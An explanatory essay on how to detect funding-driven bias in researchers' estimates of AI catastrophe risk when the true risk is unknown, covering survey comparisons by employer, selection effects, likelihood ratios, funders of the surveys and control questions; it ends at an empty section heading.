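# Detecting directional bias in AI risk research without knowing the true level of risk

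## Why directional bias is hard to measure when the true risk is unknown

AI risk researchers try to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some put the chance below 1%, others above 50%. Many work for companies that build AI or for nonprofits that exist to reduce its dangers, so funding may influence their estimates. Directional bias is systematic error toward higher risk (alarm) or lower risk (reassurance). Funding bias is directional bias that comes from who pays or employs the researcher.

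Medical researchers have a familiar way to look for funding bias. Suppose a manufacturer's trial finds that a drug halves the rate of heart attacks. Independently funded teams can repeat the trial, and doctors can eventually count the heart attacks among patients who take the drug. If company trials keep reporting larger effects than independent trials of the same drug, and patient records agree with the independent trials, investigators learn that the company trials err toward overstating the drug's benefit. The patients' outcomes provide a ground truth, a known correct answer that estimates can be checked against.

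Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are hard to check against outcomes. Every forecast stays open until a catastrophe happens, and then there may be nobody left to score it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Smaller accidents are of limited help, because people who disagree about extinction also disagree about what a smaller accident implies for it.

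Investigators must therefore look for bias indirectly. They can compare survey answers across employers, score near-term forecasts that have come due, check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, and compare estimates with market prices. They can also track how people's estimates change when they see new evidence or change jobs or funders, have many teams analyze the same data, and check the factual premises of the arguments. Each test depends on an identifying assumption, which must be true for the result to be evidence of bias rather than of something else.

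### What else can look like bias

Random errors, such as misreading a question or rounding an answer, push estimates both above and below the truth, so they mostly cancel in a large sample. The largest survey of AI researchers shows how small the remaining error can be. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, gives the median of the survey's 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Since answers must lie between 0 and 100%, with a mean of 16.2% their standard deviation can be at most about 37 percentage points. Dividing this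 by the square root of 1,321 gives a sampling error for the mean of at most about one point. By contrast, averaging would not reduce a directional bias of ten points, even with a million respondents.

Honest disagreement is harder to rule out. Two people can read the same papers, weigh them differently and arrive at 5% and 25% without an employer influencing either estimate. Such disagreement is common. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a verified record of high accuracy) about AI and the American economy. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. The forecasts concerned growth and employment rather than catastrophe, but the result is a reason not to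 assume that every disagreement reflects who pays the forecasters.

Selection also makes the views of safety nonprofit staff and AI developers differ, even if no salary or grant has ever changed anyone's mind. People who already think extinction is likely have a reason to join a safety nonprofit, while those who think it a remote risk will be more comfortable building the technology. Employers and funders also tend to choose people whose views of the problem resemble their own. Selection can still distort a field, because it determines whose estimates the public reads, but it differs from funding bias and needs a different remedy.

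Self-censorship changes what people publish without changing what they believe. For example, nine researchers at one company might privately put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40%, for a median of 10%. If the three most worried keep quiet, the median of the remaining six is 5%. Outsiders would then think the group is half as worried as it is, even though each published number is sincere. An anonymous questionnaire might recover the three missing estimates. It would not correct for a researcher whose belief had drifted toward the employer's interest, because that researcher would give the same answer in private.

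### Incentives toward alarm and toward reassurance

AI companies and safety nonprofits each have reasons to play the risk up and reasons to play it down, though people might expect companies only to play it down and nonprofits only to play it up.

An AI company can deal more easily with customers, investors and legislators when they believe its product is safe. If its researchers published a 30% chance of extinction, it could expect harder questions and perhaps stricter rules. Employees who own shares also benefit when the public is reassured. But a company can benefit from alarm too, because a technology that might end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth a great deal of money. Testing and security rules also cost a rich company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a start-up, so a market leader may welcome rules that its rivals cannot afford. Karger and colleagues cite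 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggesting that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that whole classes of jobs will disappear. Such statements could be salesmanship or candour that goes against the speaker's interests, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

A safety nonprofit depends largely on grants from donors who take the danger seriously. A finding that the danger is small would threaten its next grant and eventually its reason to exist, and its staff have often built careers and friendships around the problem. The pressure to understate the danger comes mostly from the need for access. A nonprofit can't study unreleased models without the cooperation of the companies that own them, and it may lose that cooperation if it calls a company reckless. Some of its staff may also want to work at that company later,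 and officials may listen more readily to people who sound moderate. If its donors made their money from AI, the nonprofit has a further reason not to conclude that the industry should stop.

An organisation can overstate risk on one question and understate it on another. A company benefits if people think AI in general is immensely powerful but its own models are under control. A nonprofit benefits if the problem looks grave but solvable with more funding. A survey that asks for a single probability of catastrophe mixes these biases together, so knowing each group's incentives isn't enough to predict whose estimate will be too high.

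### One unknown too many

A simple model makes the difficulty exact:

estimate = true risk + group bias + individual error

Averaging over a large group removes most of the individual error and leaves the true risk plus the group's bias. (Medians behave the same way if the individual errors fall evenly on either side of zero.) Now suppose that researchers at AI companies give a median of 5% and researchers at safety nonprofits a median of 25%. These are invented figures. Subtract one from the other and the true risk drops out, which leaves a difference of 20 points between the two biases. That is all the comparison recovers. Many different true values fit the same pair of medians:

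| If the true risk is | Company group's error | Nonprofit group's error | What the medians would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +4 points | +24 points | Both groups lean toward alarm |
| 5% | 0 | +20 points | Only the nonprofit group is biased |
| 15% | −10 points | +10 points | Opposite biases of equal size |
| 25% | −20 points | 0 | Only the company group is biased |
| 40% | −35 points | −15 points | Both groups lean toward reassurance |

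We cannot tell which row is correct by collecting more answers from the same two groups, however many we collect. Subtracting percentage points is a crude way to compare probabilities, but the problem remains if we use odds instead. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19 and 25% is 1 to 3, so the nonprofit group's odds are about 6.3 times the company group's. That ratio is the same in every row, so it is compatible with any true odds.

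Adding more groups does not help either, because each one brings a new median and a new unknown bias. Two groups give two equations in three unknowns (the true risk and the two biases), and the five groups of Karger and colleagues would give five equations in six. Close agreement between groups is also weaker evidence against bias than it looks, because a bias they all share would not create a gap between their medians.

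Estimating each group's bias requires an assumption from outside the data. One option is to assume that the groups' biases cancel, so that the average across groups is right, but nothing guarantees this. Another is to treat one group as neutral and measure the rest against it. Superforecasters are the usual choice, since they have a track record and mostly no stake in AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers and debate one another. But treating superforecasters as neutral assumes that skill on short-term questions carries over to forecasting extinction, and even on the short-term questions they were no more accurate overall than the experts, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

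So far, the model has simplified the problem by treating the whole 20-point gap as bias. In practice, the gap also reflects who joins each group and what its members know. If nonprofit staff have read more about how AI systems might deceive their developers, and company staff have seen more of how unreleased systems behave, their estimates should differ even without bias.

Two groups can give very different risk estimates for reasons other than funding. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer among attendees before an event at Harvard University was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The means were 50.5% and 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to self-selection among attendees, the different populations, the qualifying word "unimpeded" in the new version of the question, the use of answer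 ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. If the same gap had appeared between the staff of a company and the staff of a nonprofit, many readers would have immediately called it funding bias.

Randomly assigning researchers to employers would remove selection effects, but it would not show which group's risk estimates were closer to the truth. Nobody can run that experiment, but Grace and colleagues randomly assigned question formats when they asked respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents were given fixed years and estimated a probability for each; the other half were given fixed probabilities and estimated a year for each. The answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years in the fixed-years format and after 17 years in the other. Because the formats were assigned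 at random, the format must have caused the difference, but we can't tell from the experiment whether 17 or 34 is closer to the truth. Similarly, an experiment with employers could establish that working for a company lowers a researcher's estimate relative to working for a nonprofit, but not whether the company or the nonprofit had pulled the estimate away from the truth.

### How far a suggestive result should move anyone

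No single pattern proves bias, but the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pattern counts as evidence of it. The ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a survey shows a clear gap between employers 60% of the time when funding bias exists, and 40% of the time when it doesn't, because selection and differences in information also produce gaps. The likelihood ratio of a gap is then 60/40, or 1.5.

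Readers can update their view by multiplying their prior odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 here. A reader who thought funding bias was 50% likely would go from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A reader who began at 20% would end at about 27%. Both should shift a little, but neither has grounds for a confident accusation. Getting from 50% to 95% would take a ratio of 19.

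The ratio can fall to 1 if the hypothesis is vague enough. Suppose a critic claims only that companies distort their researchers' estimates, with equal probability toward reassurance (for sales) or alarm (for prestige). Company researchers' estimates would then be as likely to be above the nonprofit researchers' estimates as below them. If both orders are also equally likely without distortion, finding lower estimates in the company group is not evidence for or against the claim. To test for bias, the critic has to predict its direction before seeing the results.

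Even knowing whether a catastrophe occurred would give limited evidence about which risk estimate was right. Suppose one estimate puts the risk this century at 5% and another puts it at 25%. A century without catastrophe has a probability of 95% under the first estimate and 75% under the second, a ratio of about 1.27. Someone who considered the two estimates equally likely in 2026 would be only 56% confident in the lower one if no catastrophe had occurred by 2100. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate five to one, but there might be few or no people left to use it.

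Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several tests for bias is valid only if the results are independent of one another, both when bias exists and when it doesn't. If each of the eight kinds of test gave a weak ratio of 1.5, the product would be about 26, enough to move an undecided reader to 96% confidence that bias exists. But tests on the same people are rarely independent in this way. Someone who took a nonprofit job because they already believed the risk was high will probably also give a high number in a survey, forecast rapid AI progress and find reassuring studies unconvincing. All three would count as positive results, but they could all come from that prior belief, and the salary need not have caused any of them.

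The correct rule multiplies the ratio for the survey by the ratio for the forecasts *given* what the survey found. Suppose each test comes out positive 60% of the time with bias and 40% of the time without it, so that multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent gives 2.25. Suppose also that, because both tests pick up the same underlying outlook, a positive survey is accompanied by a positive forecasting result 90% of the time whether or not bias exists. Both tests then come out positive 54% of the time with bias (0.6 × 0.9) and 36% of the time without it (0.4 × 0.9). The combined ratio is 1.5, the same as for the survey alone. A second test adds evidence when it uses different people, or when selection could not easily produce the same result in it.

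### Who pays for the measuring

One recurring funder of the organisations that collect these estimates is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It makes grants to reduce potential risks from advanced AI, so a survey might support or undermine its worldview. It paid for the 2026 study of AI's economic effects, as Karger and colleagues state on their first page.

The XPT is a more complicated case. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, writes that Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, but he does not say who paid for it. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for the Forecasting Research Institute's future work, which it lists as totaling $6,305,675 over three years. It also lists smaller grants, including $150,000 for a project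 with forecasters who disagree about AI. The institute also works with AI companies, so it has relationships to maintain with both its funder and those companies.

In September 2023 the foundation gave the institute a further $75,000 as a prize for the published XPT results, which Schukraft calls the best recent challenge to the foundation's own view of AI. The contest he was announcing paid $225,000 across six essays, including one arguing that deceptive behaviour in AI systems is less than 1% likely to arise by default, though he adds that the judges did not endorse every conclusion. A funder that wanted only alarming work would be unlikely to award these prizes, so they are some evidence against that bias. The evidence is limited because a prize rewards work that already exists, and the deeper worry is about studies that nobody proposes because nobody expects to find money for them.

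AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of 2,778 researchers, gets its funding from similar sources. It lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grant-maker) and private donors as supporters, and says that its new work takes place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with the view that advanced AI will probably be disastrous. According to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed the most by July 2022, with more than $450,000, followed by the Future Fund with $250,000, Open Philanthropy with a little over $180,000 and Effective Altruism Funds with $75,000. Open Philanthropy also records a grant of $345,000 for an expert survey on AI progress. This most likely funded the 2023 survey or a later one, although the edition isn't in the record, because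 the grant came after an earlier one in June 2022, when the 2022 survey was already going into the field.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey leaned toward alarm. It also points to the group's funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises roughly the opposite worry, that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both complaints can persist indefinitely because the true risk is unknown.

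Funding could bias a survey without anyone falsifying an answer. It would more likely influence whom researchers ask, how they word the questions and which figure they put in the headline, and these choices have large effects. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The team assigned different wordings at random, widened its sample from two publication venues to six, and checked that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Those checks are good evidence that the sample wasn't skewed by traits such as country or career stage, but weaker evidence that it wasn't skewed by opinion of AI risk, since nobody knows the opinions of the people who never replied.

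Other surveys have more mixed funding. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also polled machine-learning researchers, acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, an OECD fellowship and the Minerva Research Initiative, a programme of the US Department of Defense. Mixed funding makes it harder to guess which way a survey might be biased, but the survey could still be biased.

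For comparisons between employers, at least, a slanted questionnaire does limited harm. Suppose the wording adds the same amount, *m*, to everybody's answer:

estimate = true risk + *m* + group bias + individual error

A survey's overall median includes all of *m*, the shift caused by the survey's wording. If the wording shifts both groups' answers equally, subtracting one group's median from the other's removes both *m* and the true risk. A critic who distrusts a survey's sponsor therefore has more reason to doubt its overall risk estimate than the gap it finds between company and nonprofit researchers.

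## Comparing risk estimates by employer in large surveys

The most direct way to look for funding bias is to ask many researchers the same question about the risk of catastrophe and compare their answers by employer. If company researchers give lower estimates than academics, their employers may have influenced them. This inference assumes that the two groups would answer alike if they all had the same employer. That requires the groups to be similar in who joined them, what they know and how willing they are to reply.

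### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

The best-documented comparison comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk. In a pilot, people offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so they offered $50 to everyone. 2,778 people took part, or 15%.

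Grace and colleagues found that respondents in industry and in academia gave the same median probability, 5%, for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. If every company had pushed its researchers to halve their estimates, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the industry median would probably have been lower. The result is therefore some evidence against a large effect of working in industry itself.

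A second question went to all respondents. It told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The medians were:

| Outcome for humanity | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
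| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The two groups agree about the bad outcomes and differ slightly about the good ones. Employers' influence could explain this, since a company benefits when its staff expect great things from the technology. Self-selection could also explain it, since people who expect great things from AI have a reason to build it. A survey with questions only about catastrophe would not have shown the difference.

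Answers differed more by where respondents had studied than by where they worked. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, against 5% for those with one from North America or Europe. The appendix compares one trait at a time, so differences in where people studied could hide a difference between employers. For example, if industry employs more people who studied in Asia, their higher answers would raise the industry median and could offset any tendency for industry jobs to lower people's estimates.

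### What equal medians can hide

A median is an imprecise measure when people answer in round numbers. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the basic extinction question was 5%, but 47% of those who received the question gave at least 10%, according to Grace and colleagues. If about another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. Two groups can also share a median of 5% even if 30% of one group and 49% of the other put the risk at 10% or more.

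The next edition of the survey shows that the median can jump when the answers change only slightly. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in December 2024. The median answer to the basic question rose from 5% to 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023, weighting each version by its number of answers, to 51%. A comparison by employer should therefore report the whole distribution for each group, or at least the share above several thresholds.

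The word "industry" creates a different problem. It covers researchers at OpenAI, whose shares may depend on how the public sees advanced AI, and researchers at a car maker who train systems to recognise road signs. Suppose a survey has 1,000 academics and 300 industry researchers, of whom 30 work at companies building the most advanced models, often called frontier companies. Suppose also that working there lowers an estimate by 10 points on average and that other firms have no effect. The industry mean then falls by just 1 point. Individual answers to the 2023 question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error of the difference between industry and academia would be

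23 × √(1/300 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.5 points

The analyst could not detect a 10-point bias at the frontier companies without knowing which 30 respondents worked there. If the survey had recorded this, the analyst could compare those respondents directly with the academics. The standard error would rise to about 4.3 points because the group is so small, but the 10-point gap would be more than twice that. These group sizes are invented, but in any survey that lumps companies together, recording specific employers can make a bias easier to detect, even though each group is smaller.

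The real surveys probably include few researchers at frontier companies. The 2024 team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the team thinks these researchers are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its names. If so, the people with the most to gain from reassurance were the least likely to receive the questionnaire.

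Even a precise employer label would miss some financial interests. The AI Impacts questionnaire did not cover share ownership or research funding. A professor whose laboratory runs on a grant from Google counts as an academic, and an engineer who owns no shares in her employer counts as industry. If money does affect estimates, this misclassification makes the two groups' estimates look more alike than they would if the survey sorted people by financial interest. Academics and company researchers also train in the same departments, go to the same conferences and often want the same jobs, so both groups could share a bias.

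If the 85% who did not reply all thought the risk was below 1%, the median AI researcher would think so too. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that respondents and non-respondents differ that much. About 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few could have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough ceiling on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if that whole 10.3% gave the highest answers, removing them would shift the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which AI Impacts reports is still 5%.

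This is a good defence of the overall median, but comparing employers also requires that worry about AI risk affect people's willingness to respond in the same way in both groups. Worried academics can answer an anonymous survey without much thought for their university's reputation, but worried company researchers may hesitate, which would make company staff look calmer than they are. They may instead be especially glad of the chance to answer, which would make company staff look more worried than they are. AI Impacts compared response rates across some groups and found that women took part at about 66% of the general rate and people who had studied in Asia at 84%. A similar comparison for each large employer, using the affiliations on the published papers, would show whether some companies' staff respond less often, but not whether the worried staff are the ones who don't respond.

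### People who have thought about the problem

The median estimate for extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little, a ratio of about 1.9 in odds. The medians for industry and academia did not differ. When a safety nonprofit's staff are more worried than an AI company's, how much they have thought about the subject is therefore another possible explanation, since the nonprofit's staff think about catastrophe for a living and most of the company's engineers do not.

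The nonprofit's higher estimate could reflect knowledge if the arguments for danger are good, since studying good arguments should raise a person's estimate. If the arguments are bad but absorbing, it could reflect an error that funding didn't cause. Grace and colleagues point out that people may also think about the topic *because* they are worried. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but recording the same people's estimates before and after they study the arguments might.

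The evidence on familiarity is also inconsistent. One table in the 2024 preprint of the survey reports that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little about it. But the next table puts the median for that outcome at 5% in both groups. Both can't be right, because if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must be above 10% too. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the full sample, in which only 38% gave that outcome at least 10%. The safer reading is that familiarity was associated with a modestly higher answer to the question about extinction and with no difference in the median answer about long-run outcomes.

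### Separating out the frontier companies

A survey can avoid the problem with the word "industry" by recruiting staff of frontier companies as a separate group. Karger and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects, where the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. Such differences can still matter, because a bias that is small compared with ordinary disagreement can be large compared with the risk itself. Suppose that the answers within each of two equally large groups have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the groups' means are 4 points apart. Knowing someone's group then explains about 1% of the variation in the answers, so it is nearly useless for predicting an individual's answer. Yet if the true value is 5%, a shift of 4 points in a group's average is a serious error for anyone who relies on that group for advice.

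The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Individual forecasts vary widely, though. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open problem in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

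LEAP's profession labels don't separate experts by the financial interests that matter for funding bias. A policy professional may work for a ministry, a safety nonprofit or an AI company's lobbying office. The format of some questions also makes groups hard to compare. In one question about the speed of AI progress, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected its report after a reader criticized it. An industry researcher who expects rapid progress and an economist who doesn't could both answer 23% if they know the panel's views, even though they disagree about the speed of progress.

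The median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. We would expect this gap if company heads exaggerated to promote their products, but we would also expect it from selection, because few people who expect little from AI start a company to build it. Chief executives also speak in public under their own names, so their statements may differ from the answers they would give in an anonymous questionnaire.

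Interviews with company staff are no substitute for a survey. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes conversations that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026 with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and says it mostly got those who had something to say, with a disproportionate number from safety teams. We can therefore infer little about the typical employee from these estimates. The interviews do show that "works at an AI company" is a poor description of someone's incentives. Nanda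 says he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk, so his job and his belief in the danger support each other, much as they would at a nonprofit. When asked whether such warnings are marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the wording of the 2023 AI Impacts survey to question general-purpose language models from a large online catalogue. It ran 666 combinations of model and reasoning setting five times each, got 3,220 valid answers, and recorded whether each developer was American, Chinese or from elsewhere. These answers can't be treated as a panel of thousands of experts, because the models learned from much the same public text, including earlier surveys and the arguments about them, and developers often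 train new models on the output of old ones. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.5, the average of 3,220 answers would be about as precise as the average of two independent ones, because the effective sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.5). Models also have no salary or shares. A difference between developers' models could show that the developers trained them to discuss risk differently, but it would not reveal what the developers' staff believe.

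### Disputes about the wording

Critics object that AI Impacts' questions prompt respondents to think about extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained to Scientific American that many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective. The question about long-run outcomes, for example, makes respondents assume that machines will surpass humans at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts.

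In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London make a broader objection. They argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for anyone who would describe the risks differently. In the summer of 2024 they ran their own survey, writing to 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysing 4,260 responses. In response to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

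The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is a median estimate of the chance of extinction. Someone can put that chance at 5% and still worry most about fake videos, which she sees every week. The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers, because it counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, or less if some answers fell under several headings. Even 12% is a small minority, so the team's main finding still holds. Most AI researchers don't bring up extinction when nobody else mentions it first.

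AI Impacts had already replied to criticisms of this kind. Half of its respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. It used several wordings, and all produced medians of 5% or 10%. It also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on a guess about how dangerous it is, and that researchers' guesses are better than the unspoken guesses of whoever happens to decide. It contrasts its 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey, whose team reports 7.6%. The two UCL figures seem to differ because about 7.6% of the people invited started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 responses in the final analysis are about 4.3% of the invitations.

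Comparing employers cancels out the effect of a question's wording only if the wording shifts both groups' answers equally, and the UCL survey gives a reason to doubt that it does. Among researchers who consider artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches humans across the board) inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of other researchers. A question that asks people to assume AGI will exist changes much more for those who don't expect it than for those who already do. If company researchers are more likely to expect AGI, the question will shift academics' answers more than theirs, and the wording alone could create or conceal a gap between the two groups.

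O'Donovan and colleagues also split their answers by sector, because they expected researchers' worries to depend on where they worked. Researchers in firms agreed more often than those in other sectors that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. A bias toward reassurance could explain this, but so could firms' staff understanding the technology better than the public does, although similar shares in every sector said that most people do not understand the risks.

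Answers to the open question followed a less clear pattern. After rounding, 0% of researchers in firms named environmental damage as their main worry, against 2% in universities and research organisations. Such damage is a common complaint against companies that run large data centres. But researchers in firms were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%), which are also awkward subjects for companies that sell automation and benefit from enthusiasm about it. Loyalty to an employer alone should have lowered all three figures. Perhaps people in firms see more exaggerated marketing and more redundancies, or perhaps they care less about the environment for reasons unrelated to work.

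The UCL team sorted answers under 51 headings and looked for links with five characteristics. If it had tested every combination, it would have made 255 comparisons, and about 13 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The gaps for hype and environment have a reported p-value of 0.00002, low enough to remain significant after correcting for that many tests. However, the paper gives the same p-value for a third, unrelated comparison, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure. It gives no p-value for the gap on job losses.

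### Comparisons without a stake

Risk estimates could differ between two employers because one attracts more pessimistic people. To check, a researcher can include people who have no financial stake in the answers, or questions unrelated to that stake.

The 2022 XPT included specialists in nuclear and biological risks, whose careers do not depend on AI. Grace and colleagues list the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

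| Group | Median | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The existential-risk experts gave the highest median, as critics of the field would expect, but there were only 15 of them, and their interval overlaps heavily with those of the other two expert groups. The nuclear and biological specialists are a better test of whether money influences estimates, because they had little to gain from alarm about AI. Yet their median was about five times the superforecasters' and not far below the AI experts'. This suggests that people who study disasters share an outlook, regardless of which disaster they are paid to study. However, some foundations fund work on both AI and pandemics, and AI can contribute to nuclear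 or biological catastrophes, so the result is not proof.

Control questions help separate general pessimism from views about AI. In the same survey, the researcher also asks company and nonprofit staff about a danger in which neither group has a stake, such as a large volcanic eruption or a war between two distant countries. If the nonprofit's staff give higher estimates for every danger, their higher estimate for AI is partly general pessimism, and the researcher can use the gap on the control questions to work out how much to subtract.

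In the invented example from the previous section, the nonprofit staff's odds of an AI catastrophe were about 6.3 times the company staff's. Suppose the company staff put the risk of the control danger at 4% and the nonprofit staff put it at 8%. Those are odds of 1 to 24 and 2 to 23, so the nonprofit staff's odds are about 2.1 times the company staff's. Dividing 6.3 by 2.1 gives 3, the part of the gap specific to AI. This calculation doesn't require knowing the true risk of the control danger either.

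The remaining ratio of 3 is not yet a measure of funding bias. The calculation assumes that general pessimism multiplies the odds of every danger by the same factor. Control questions remove this pessimism, but the ratio still includes the effects of AI-specific differences other than funding. People who join an AI safety nonprofit typically do so because AI worries them more than volcanoes do, and they know more about AI than about volcanoes.

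Questions about different AI risks test the influence of financial interests more directly, because employers have stakes in some of the risks and not in others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides material for such a comparison. It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something far short of extinction, for instance more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If developers took pragmatic precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, including dangerous capabilities, environmental harm and unemployment.

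If funding bias affects how people rate a list of risks like this one, the ratings should differ by employer in specific ways. Company staff should give low ratings to the risks that would bring regulation or lawsuits on their own employer, but ordinary ratings to the misuse of AI by foreign governments. They should also expect more than other respondents do from precautions that companies can take voluntarily. Staff of a nonprofit that works on rogue AI should rate that risk higher than staff of a nonprofit that works on unemployment do, and the order should reverse for job losses. Selection could produce much of the same pattern, since people choose to work on the causes that worry them. But it doesn't obviously explain why a company's staff would worry less about exactly those risks for which their own employer would be liable.

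In a stricter version, staff of competing companies rate both their own employer and the rival. Suppose employees of company A put the chance of a serious accident within five years at 2% for A and 6% for its rival B, while employees of B put it at 5% for A and 3% for B. Each group rates its own employer as safer, A's staff by 4 points and B's staff by 2. Both groups are rating the same two companies, so without favouritism they should see the same difference between A and B, whatever the real risks are. Because the differences they report run in opposite directions, the groups are 6 points apart, which is an average lean of 3 points toward one's own employer. General pessimism doesn't affect this result as long as it adds the same amount to both of a person's ratings.

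Two innocent explanations would remain. Employees know about their own company's precautions but not the rival's, so each group might honestly overestimate the risk at the other company. And a careful researcher will have joined whichever company she thought was safer. Surveying new employees in their first week and again two years later would help with the second explanation, because an opinion that led someone to take the job should already appear in the first survey. To address the first explanation, the survey could show both groups the same independent safety audit of each company before they answer.

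## Scoring resolved forecasts by the forecaster's affiliation

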